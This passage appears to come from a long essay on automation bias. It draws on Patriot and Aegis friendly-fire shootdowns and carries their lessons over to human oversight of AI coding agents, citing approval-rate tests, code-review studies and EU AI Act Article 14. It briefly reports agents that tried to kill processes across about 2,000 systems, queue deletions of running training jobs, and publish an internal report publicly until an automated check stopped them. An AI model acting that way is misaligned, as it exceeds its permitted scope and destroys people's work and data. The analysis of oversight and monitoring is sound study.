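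A captain who chooses the settings is less likely than Patriot's tactical director to forget which mode the system is in. Aegis practice might therefore have prevented the launch on 2 April, if Hawley's account is right. The practice offers much less protection against the captain's own mistakes. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg both decided to fire and were wrong about the target.

The Navy's record in the Red Sea still looks better than Patriot's in 2003. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. In these accounts of the campaign, Gettysburg's two shots are the only ones at friendly jets, whereas two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft. But the Red Sea figure counts attempted attacks rather than engagements, and the Navy may not have made every mistake public. The two campaigns may also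 have had different mixes of missiles and friendly flights, which would affect the share of wrongful shots.

The crews differ in other ways too. An Aegis cruiser has an experienced captain, a large watch team and information from other ships and aircraft, while a junior officer may be in charge of a Patriot control station. If Aegis crews do make fewer mistakes, the reason could be their rank, their numbers or their sensors rather than how they use automation.

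### Inferring cause from accidents

The table compares six shootdowns whose causes are reasonably well documented.

| Shootdown | Did the computer wrongly label the target a threat? | Was there an identification problem? | Did the shooters fear an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | The crew linked the airliner to a military code | Yes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No | The helicopters gave no valid friendly reply | No |
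| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | The aircraft's IFF was silent | Yes |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | Yes | The batteries and command post shared a false identification | Yes |
| Flight 752, 2020 | None reported | A misaligned radar gave the wrong direction | Yes |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | None reported | The ship's IFF and data link were unreliable | Yes |

These cases rule out the strongest version of the supervisory explanation, that people shoot down friendly aircraft only when a machine has given them a wrong label. A few counterexamples are enough to do that, however they were selected.

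We can't tell from the six cases in the table how much each condition raises the risk, because all six are failures. Four of them involved a problem with IFF replies or codes. If two-thirds of all encounters between air defences and friendly aircraft involve such a problem, finding it in two-thirds of the accidents would be no evidence that it makes them more likely. The same is true of automation, poor communications and permissive rules. To measure the effects of these conditions, investigators would need to know about crews that faced them and held fire. Battery Alpha on 2 April and Echo's crew the following day are rare public examples. They show that Patriot's supervisors could reject a false missile symbol when they had time or had already learned to distrust the system.

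We can sometimes learn more from the order of events in a single accident than from comparing cases. If Hawley is right about 2 April, the automatic mode turned the tactical director's order into a launch. That is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that on-the-loop control itself contributed to a death, though the false identification still had to come first. In the Tornado case, the main evidence for the supervisory explanation is that the Army had trained the crew to trust the system and that they accepted its label. The supervisory role was probably one of several necessary causes, but a crew without that training might also have fired at something that seemed to be diving towards them.

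Armed forces could test these judgements with their own systems' records, if they counted the alarms that crews rejected as well as those they acted on. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a data recorder, according to McCarthy.

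## Which remedies work?

The quickest remedy for the shootdowns was the Air Force's order of April 2003, which took the decision to fire away from Patriot units. The order slowed the units' response to ballistic missiles, which did no harm in that war only because Iraq fired no more of them at the units. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held this authority in 2017. This makes the later reforms hard to judge from combat, because even a lack of further shootdowns in those years could have been due to the Air Force's control rather than to better crews.

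### What the Army changed

After the war, some Patriot units routinely kept their launchers on standby, the precaution that had gone wrong on 2 April. The Army then gave them a better way to double-check a target, a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal. When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly consents to the engagement, so an order to ready the launchers cannot start a launch by itself. This prevents the tactical director's mistake, but not the mistake made by the crew that shot down the Tornado.

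The Army also came to doubt that "two people inside a van" should be making these decisions. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, with a larger team similar to the one that runs an Aegis cruiser in combat. If the idea worked, this team would decide when Patriot fired. Hawley said it would succeed only if the team understood the situation better than the old crews did and still decided fast enough. These conditions conflict because getting information from outside the battery takes time. Without that information, extra people looking at the same symbols may add little. Skitka's students followed about as many wrong instructions in pairs as they did alone.

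New software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), was meant to correct many of the faults that had shown up in the war. The Army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to check its classifications. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong perhaps the most important change. But the courses did not get much longer, and the Army added most of the new material to the old curriculum.

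### The 2006 test

The Army tested the software and the new team together between the summer of 2006 and early 2007. Hawley and his colleagues had watched the test unit prepare for most of a year and were alarmed that the soldiers were completing the scheduled training events without reaching the intended standard of performance.

During the test, crews again engaged friendly aircraft by mistake. The system also kept dropping tracks or matching them up wrongly, and units kept losing their network connections, all of which can lead to such mistakes. Hawley calls these events "all-too-frequent" but gives no counts. The Army's evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the software.

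The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether weapons work in the hands of ordinary soldiers, was somewhat milder. According to its 2007 report, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the new software increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the standard, but Patriot exchanged information with other services' systems much better than it had in 2002. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not recreate the night of 2 April, when two batteries and a command post reinforced one another's error.

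The test shows that a unit trained in the Army's usual way could not make the reforms work reliably. It doesn't show that the software or the larger team was a bad idea because, as Hawley points out, when a poorly prepared unit does badly in a test, nobody can tell whether the equipment or the preparation was at fault. Officials made it even harder to tell by rewriting test events to get around the soldiers' weaknesses.

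Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school to build a demonstration course around a different training method, deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on specific weaknesses while an expert watches and corrects them. The instructors were soldiers who were expert at the job, and the trainees came from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports in Armed Forces Journal that the course worked well and was well received, but he gives no scores. Units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little about the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

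### Later tests

DOT&E repeatedly found problems with the training of Patriot operators. After tests of the next software version in 2009 and 2010, it wrote that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. It again listed inadequate training among the problems from the following version's test, which it had reported on in April 2013. In 2017 DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as in all three earlier user tests. Patriot hit all five of its flight-test targets that year. In 2018 DOT&E reported that the training shortfalls continued and that there were new problems with how the system suited its users. The test data nevertheless supported fielding the software and producing Patriot's newest interceptor at the full rate.

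Some of DOT&E's requests to the Army for better Patriot testing stayed open for years. Its 2005 request to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft was still open in 2017, as was its 2007 request for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile. Its 2006 request for simulators that could model IFF was still open in 2010. All three matter to the Tornado case, in which the computer mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile. The jet's IFF set was silent, and many other coalition aircraft were in the air. In 2017 DOT&E also wanted the Army to launch test targets without announcing them. A crew that knows when a target is coming does not have to stay alert for it, so an announced launch is a poor test of vigilance.

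By then the Army had satisfied 15 of 25 earlier recommendations, and "inadequate for complex engagements" covers more than friendly fire. But four user tests over more than a decade are good evidence that the training problem went beyond early faults in one version of the software.

The Army's more ambitious remedy is the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other radars in one network. In principle it can give a crew a view of the same object from a different kind of radar, which crews lacked in 2003. It could also spread one radar's mistake to everyone on the network, as the link between batteries did on 2 April that year.

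Its first user test, in 2016, went badly. DOT&E reports that for most of one phase the screens showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to find the tracks that mattered. The system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a serious failure; the requirement was 90%. In surveys, 40% of operators complained of poor training. Soldiers also could not coordinate effectively with the people who identify tracks and authorise engagements.

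Judson (2023), in *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump*, reports that the programme had already fallen about four years behind and that Poland was due to use the system in earnest before the US Army did. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* records that the Army finished a full operational test in October 2022 and received approval for full-rate production the following April. DOT&E's findings on whether soldiers could operate the system and whether their training was adequate are classified. A year later, DOT&E reported that its assessment had not changed.

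A follow-on test began in June 2025, after trouble with the simulated threats delayed it. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it was expected to finish by the end of March 2026 and lead to another classified report. The Army publicised one part of the test, in which soldiers shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) presents the intercepts as a success against threats in a contested environment. The public therefore knows that the new system can hit missiles, but not whether its operators can recognise when it has wrongly identified something as a missile.

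### Why the warnings changed so little

An investigator later said that Hawley's 1992 paper had predicted the shootdowns, but the paper was an unpublished draft. Hawley wrote it during a project on automated command at Fort Bliss, to support his argument that the Army should be cautious about automatic mode. He raised the matter several times with the people developing the system and its training, but "got nowhere". The project ended late that year and he moved to other work. The Army Research Laboratory published a version in 2005, two years after the deaths.

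The Army also had an official programme for catching such problems, which had been reviewing Patriot since the mid-1980s. In about 2006 the officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how the programme could have missed them for 20 years. Hawley reread its assessments and test reports. They dealt largely with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on users' opinions. They did not discuss whether operators could still control the system effectively, or mention the Vincennes or the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, although specialists had written widely about both. The reviewers had kept assessing Patriot as a manually operated weapon after its crews had become supervisors.

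Opinion surveys are a poor way to find this kind of problem, because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". DOT&E still uses them, and wrote in its 2026 report that they are often the only way to measure workload, fatigue and frustration. That is reasonable, since only the operator knows how frustrated he is. But testers can't learn from a survey whether he would notice a wrongly labelled aircraft, so they have to test him with one.

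Some of the trouble appeared in early test results, but officials commonly dismissed it as isolated training issues that the schools or units could fix later. According to Hawley, most of those fixes never came. The label mattered because the Army handled hardware and training faults differently. If a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme's manager had to produce a "get well" plan before the Army would release the equipment, and an independent evaluator monitored the repair. If it exposed a training fault, the evaluator could tell the commands in charge of training but could not require them to reply. A problem classified as a training issue therefore no longer blocked release, and nobody in particular had to solve it.

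This happened again after the 2006 test. Hawley describes "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release of the software, with fixes promised for later. The formal request mostly left out the problems with operators and training. His account gives one side of the dispute, but DOT&E's later reports support his complaint that the training was not fixed.

Operators needed better training, so classifying a problem as a training problem was wrong only when training alone could not solve it. No course can give an operator more than ten seconds to decide, or a second source of information. Design changes don't remove the need for training either. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that operators had to learn something new each time their control over Patriot was improved.

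Hawley wants air defence units to work more like the crews of nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, who handle dangerous work reliably by staying wary of small errors. He concedes that such habits are hard to keep up and can put a unit at odds with the rest of its service. They also may not carry over from one job to another. In 2024, for example, the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman shot down one of its own jets.

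### Remedies for the person at the console

Psychologists have proposed several ways to help supervisors catch a machine's errors. The experiments on attention, deference and skill give some idea of how well each would work in air defence and what drawbacks it would have.

Crews who see many machine failures in training, such as false missile tracks, should be better at spotting one in war, because people who practise on frequent signals go on detecting more of them after the signals become rare. The main difficulty is inventing new failures, since crews soon recognise a scenario they have seen before. If half the missiles in training are false, crews may also hesitate over real ones. Trainers could reduce that risk by including real missiles that look doubtful and marking crews down for hesitating over real missiles as well as for accepting false ones.

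**Accountability.** Skitka's students made more errors if they felt that the computer had relieved them of responsibility, which suggests that making people answer for their decisions could help. But if an operator fears a reprimand for wrongful shots, he may demand more evidence before approving any shot. He would then prevent more wrongful shots but let more real missiles through, without getting better at telling which targets are missiles. An army would do better to hold him responsible for checking, for example by asking afterwards what evidence he consulted besides the symbol. Even this would be unfair to a crew that had no time to check.

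**Handing work back.** Airline pilots in Casner's study let their minds wander less when they flew by hand, though they may have flown less precisely. During quiet periods, Patriot crews could disable their launchers, turn off automatic identification and label tracks themselves. In a war like that of 2003, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,370 sorties a day, they would have plenty of tracks to label. But nearly all of that practice would be on friendly aircraft, and the crew would be slower to respond if a real attack began.

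**Showing uncertainty.** A display could give the odds that a track is a missile instead of a plain missile symbol. General warnings seem to do little, since Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. A figure for each track might do more if it were correct, but the correct figure depends on how many enemy missiles there are. With the same error rate per flight, a missile symbol is far more likely to be correct in a war with 900 enemy missiles than in one with nine. A computer set up for the larger war would have overstated the odds in the smaller one. It may be more useful to show the operator the track's speed and height, whether IFF is working, and whether a different type of sensor agrees. But each extra item takes time to read, and some can mislead. Echo's display showed that several batteries were following the track, which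 made the false missile more convincing.

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer.** People who judge first may still abandon a correct answer. Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues judged first, yet often gave way to a robot that disagreed. The expert pathologists also judged first, but seldom adopted the computer's estimate. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but judging first probably protects skilled people better than unsure ones.

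A Patriot station has two consoles, so one operator could judge each missile track by its speed, height and course with the computer's label hidden. Suppose, using invented figures, that he would recognise 60% of false missiles this way, and that an operator who sees the label would recognise 10%. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 64%, compared with 19% for two operators who both see the label. The real gain would be smaller, because they would share a radar and so make some of the same mistakes. The operator without the label would also doubt some real missiles, and the crew would have to settle each disagreement before the missile arrived.

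One simple remedy is to let people take back an answer. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could do so missed far fewer rare targets. The Patriot missile system's adjustable override time could give operators that chance, but only when the battery has seconds to spare. A pause alone may not be enough, because people who had to wait before answering still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

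**Planted errors.** Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and shows which of them miss weapons. Trainers could plant false labels on a Patriot display in the same way. If one track in 100 has a wrong label, adding ten planted ones raises the share to 10%. To reach 50%, the level at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed few targets, trainers would have to plant 98, which nearly doubles the number of tracks. The greater danger is that an operator takes a real missile for a test, because the crew can't pause the missile to check, as airport staff can pause the belt. Planting errors therefore suits exercises and quiet watches better than combat. It would also have been pointless in Kuwait in 2003, because false missiles were already common there.

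Of these remedies, practicing with false tracks and hiding the label seem the most promising for a Patriot crew, because both push operators to use evidence beyond the symbol. The Army has tried a version of this kind of practice, and it seems to have helped when the teaching was good. None of the six gives a crew more time, and several take up some of the time it has.

### When closer control costs lives

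Hawley is less optimistic about automated weapons than he once was, but he still supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more ballistic missiles than people can keep up with. In such an attack, an operator who trusts the system too little and insists on examining each track can get people killed, just as one who trusts it too much can.

Suppose that 30 missiles come within a battery's reach in one minute, and an operator needs five seconds to judge and approve each shot. He can approve 12, so 18 missiles get through even if he makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the computer labels one friendly aircraft as a missile during the attack, and he has an even chance of catching the error. His checking then saves half an aircraft on average but lets 18 missiles through. With only one missile and plenty of warning, he might be able to check the shot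 and still stop the missile.

In a mass attack, each missile symbol is also more likely to mark a real missile, since there are more missiles for the same number of friendly flights. Both changes favour letting the machine fire. It seems sensible for commanders to decide in advance when, at which targets and in which airspace the system may fire without approval, and to require approval otherwise. Weapon Safe makes this arrangement possible. The arrangement also fits Hawley's advice that crews should learn from experience which situations the system handles well, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole.

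But someone has to recognise a mass attack, and the display can be wrong about that too. On 3 April 2003 Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, all of them false. Under a rule to switch to automatic whenever more than ten missiles appeared, the battery would have started firing at false targets with friendly aircraft in the area. The signal to switch should therefore come from something other than the battery's own radar, such as satellites that detect missile launches.

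Mixed attacks are harder to handle because drones and cruise missiles fly low and relatively slowly, among the friendly jets sent up to stop them. A large attack can overwhelm the operators just when identification is most difficult. That was roughly the situation over Kuwait in March 2026, when the United States lost three F-15Es to friendly fire during an Iranian drone attack. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes the Army's air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history, and reports that the fight is making the Army rethink its strategy. The Army can reasonably give up some human checking to gain speed against ballistic missiles, but it needs both speed and checking when drones and aircraft are mixed together. Faster approval won't help much in a mixed attack unless the crew can also tell which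 tracks are friendly.

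## What does this record imply for people who oversee capable AI?

An AI coding agent takes a goal from a user, then writes software, runs commands and revises the results with little help. Many of these agents wait for the user's approval before running a risky command. The user's job is then much like that of a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode, who has to consent to an action the machine has chosen. A user who turns off these approval requests is closer to an operator in automatic mode, who can only interrupt the machine.

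| | Patriot crew in 2003 | Person overseeing a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Very low per flight, but high among missile symbols | Probably low per command, but there may be thousands of commands a day |
| Time to decide | Seconds, or perhaps a minute | As long as the user likes, but the work waits |
| Independent evidence | Little, and slow to arrive | Often available, since the user can read the code or run the program |
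| Feedback | Rare in training, and too late in combat | Quick when a program crashes, slow or absent when a defect is hidden |
| Reversibility | None once the interceptor hits | Good for most changes to files, poor for leaks and deleted data |
| Could the overseer do the task? | Not against ballistic missiles | Often, but more slowly, and less often as agents improve |

The biggest difference is that a Patriot crew must decide before a missile arrives, whereas an AI agent can wait for review. But if the agent makes hundreds of decisions a day, a user who studies each one loses most of the benefit of having it. Volume can therefore limit how carefully a reviewer checks decisions, as speed does for a Patriot crew.

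Refusing is also much less risky with an AI agent. A developer who rejects a safe command usually loses a few minutes, while a Patriot crew that holds fire against a real missile may die. A rule requiring human consent would therefore only slow an agent down, though the same rule could leave a battery defenseless.

A user can reasonably approve some commands without much thought, because many mistakes can be undone, but others deserve a careful look. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check stopped that agent, as well as another that tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal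 drive.

A developer can also run the program and see what it does, which is better evidence than a Patriot crew could get. But if the agent wrote both the program and the tests, passing them may mean little. Both could contain the same misunderstanding, much as the two batteries that agreed on 2 April relied on the same kind of radar.

The lessons about attention and judgement carry over best to overseeing AI, because an overseer still has to notice a rare error among many correct outputs and know enough to recognise it. The lessons about split-second decisions and fear of attack mostly don't apply.

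### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer might approve even more, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The test of their oversight is whether they refuse the dangerous commands.

To find out, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check on which commands can run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

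Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most vigilance experiments found a much smaller fall. The rarity of dangerous commands may explain some of the difference between early and late prompts, since someone who has approved 50 safe commands has reason to expect the next to be safe too. People who click without reading also get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of the testers who saw the dangerous command late.

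The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. And a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, but reports that only about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they probably don't account for all of the gap between 14% and 89%.

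Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors users catch. But it suggests that people push back when they face only a few decisions and those decisions concern what they want done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work. Patriot's commanders had a similar opportunity before the war, when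 they set the classification criteria and planned the routes of returning aircraft.

Many users have moved themselves from in the loop to on the loop. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of behaviour to "approval fatigue". Patriot crews became supervisors over decades of upgrades, but a software user can become one in a minute by changing a setting.

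Even people with enough time and evidence can miss an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, and others misread the evidence they had. The study is small, but it suggests that giving reviewers more time won't help much unless they know what to look for.

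### Reviewing twice as much code

When a programmer proposes a change to shared software, called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had risen by only half, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

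Human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approving about twice as many changes without comment. That looks like people spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

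Quality did not visibly fall. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious defects, or AI reviewers caught the defects that people now missed. The defects may also have been too subtle to show up in these measures, which He and colleagues acknowledge miss many defects and maintenance problems. Similarly, the Army could learn little from Patriot's apparent success against Scuds about how the system would treat friendly jets.

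Public software projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects related to AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before their AI agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain the low rate.

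### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to repay, so the professionals' pay could depend on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

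One group decided alone. Another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The experimenters told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI strongly recommended the applicant with the better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

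Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. But these professionals rejected good advice about as readily as bad. A Patriot operator who did the same would veto correct shots about as readily as mistaken ones. People who reject much of a machine's advice can also still adopt its bias.

The payments were only a few euros, and participants got no feedback on their choices. In interviews afterwards, some asked for feedback and for guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an instruction to "use your judgement" may not stop discrimination that seems to serve the company. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with simulated AI advice, in which people's hiring choices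 also reflected the AI's bias.

### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each action needs almost 14 hours to check them all. If he catches 30% of the harmful ones, about twice the rate of Anthropic's testers, he still misses an average of 3.5 a day.

Now suppose engineers make harmful actions ten times rarer, and the company responds by running ten times as many actions. The agent still takes five harmful actions a day, but reviewing everything takes 139 hours, or more than 17 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, more harmful actions will get past them each day, even though each action is less likely to be harmful.

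Sorting the actions first helps much more. Suppose an automated check flags 89% of harmful actions and 1% of safe ones. It flags about 104 actions a day, roughly one in 23 of them harmful. The reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in three and a half hours. If he wrongly releases a fifth of the harmful actions he sees, about 1.4 harmful actions get through each day, including 0.55 that the check missed.

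Blocking everything the check flagged would let only those 0.55 through, but it would also stop 100 safe actions. In this arrangement, the reviewer therefore makes the agent more useful but slightly less safe, and whether the reviewer is worth having depends on how much those 100 actions matter.

### Does human review fail as AI improves?

These figures support the pessimistic view that human review fails as AI becomes more capable. The volume of work outgrows the number of reviewers, errors become rarer and harder to see, and reviewers who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it. He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write.

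But people do catch some errors. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, people have taken over from self-driving cars in danger, British child-welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice, and millions of chatbot users have spotted factual errors. In these cases the error was conspicuous, or the person had information the machine lacked. People will probably be able to judge whether an agent has delivered what they asked for long after they stop being able to check each step. The pessimistic view is therefore more convincing about reviewing every action than about reviewing plans and results.

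Another view is that a human veto over a more accurate machine adds errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

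In one example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. In a bird-identification task, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

Later work has not overturned this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, found an average loss of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 results, although people with AI still did better than people alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the team's earlier analysis had found no overall loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. Results varied widely in both analyses, so the averages don't predict what will happen in any particular job.

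Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Walter (2023) cites research on American judges who overruled an algorithm's recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. If the judges had followed the recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss of public safety.

If a machine has accuracy a, and a person with a veto corrects a share w of its wrong answers but spoils a share r of its right ones, the person reduces the number of errors only if (1 − a) × w is greater than a × r. For a machine that is right 73% of the time, w must be more than 2.7 times r. For the agent in the example, it must be more than 1,999 times r. A reviewer who stops 1.5 harmful actions a day but wrongly blocks just two of the 9,995 safe ones adds more errors than they remove.

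That conclusion assumes that blocking a safe action is as bad as allowing a harmful one. If a harmful action did 1,000 times as much damage, the reviewer could block almost 1,500 safe actions a day and still be useful. Most of the experiments measured something like average accuracy, so they can't settle whether a person should have the power to stop an agent from deleting a database.

Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory AI was about 92% accurate, compared with about 85% for the other AI. An employer who wanted to avoid discrimination would still have had good reason to overrule it.

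### Redesigning and measuring review

Vaccaro and colleagues want designers to combine people with AI by giving each the parts of a task that it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tried this, and the average gain was too uncertain to prove much. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Combining independent judgements looks more promising. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the AI systems made different errors, which cancelled out. The groups pooled everyone's diagnoses rather than asking one tired person to approve or reject a machine's answer.

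Feedback could also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether people can learn when to rely on an AI. But the evidence on teaching people about an algorithm's flaws is mixed. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people identify a biased algorithm, while The Parliament Magazine reports that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even with an explanation and repeated practice. Recognising that a machine is biased may be easier than knowing whether to follow a particular piece of its advice.

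Organisations can at least measure whether their reviewers catch errors. The dangerous prompt in Anthropic's test was planted, and the real command behind it was unchanged, so the test put nothing at risk. A company could run the same test on its own staff. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

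The view that human review can work if organisations redesign and measure it seems the most reasonable of the three, though it is also the least tested. The studies of coding agents show that people do poorly when they approve one command after another, but they don't yet show how well people would do under a better arrangement.

### Using AI to check AI

Companies are already handing much of this work to other AI systems, such as Anthropic's auto mode and the AI reviewers in He's study. The main attraction is that these systems don't tire, since auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long a session lasted.

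A second AI, like a second radar or a second doctor, helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. A checker built on the same model as the agent, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes.

A person may not catch the dangerous commands that an automated checker misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have refused about 16 if people and auto mode had made mistakes independently, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people too. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

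AI review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the growing volume of AI-written code. Most developers in the study used AI to help them understand proposed changes, but 89% also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is extra work.

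In auto mode, people mainly handle the hard cases. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Bainbridge's objection to leaving people the hardest cases applies here. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which makes sense if they have few such changes and know the systems well.

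### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, lending, education and criminal justice, and safety components of some regulated products. A general coding agent would often fall outside these categories.

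Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 covers competence, authority and a means to stop the machine, which are three of the five conditions for real control. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not explicitly require evidence from outside the system.

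Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a mismatch in who is responsible for it. The provider that builds the system must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias also depends on the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversight. In the Patriot case, the deployer was the Army, and its training, staffing and doctrine did at least as much as the manufacturer's design to make crews trust the machine.

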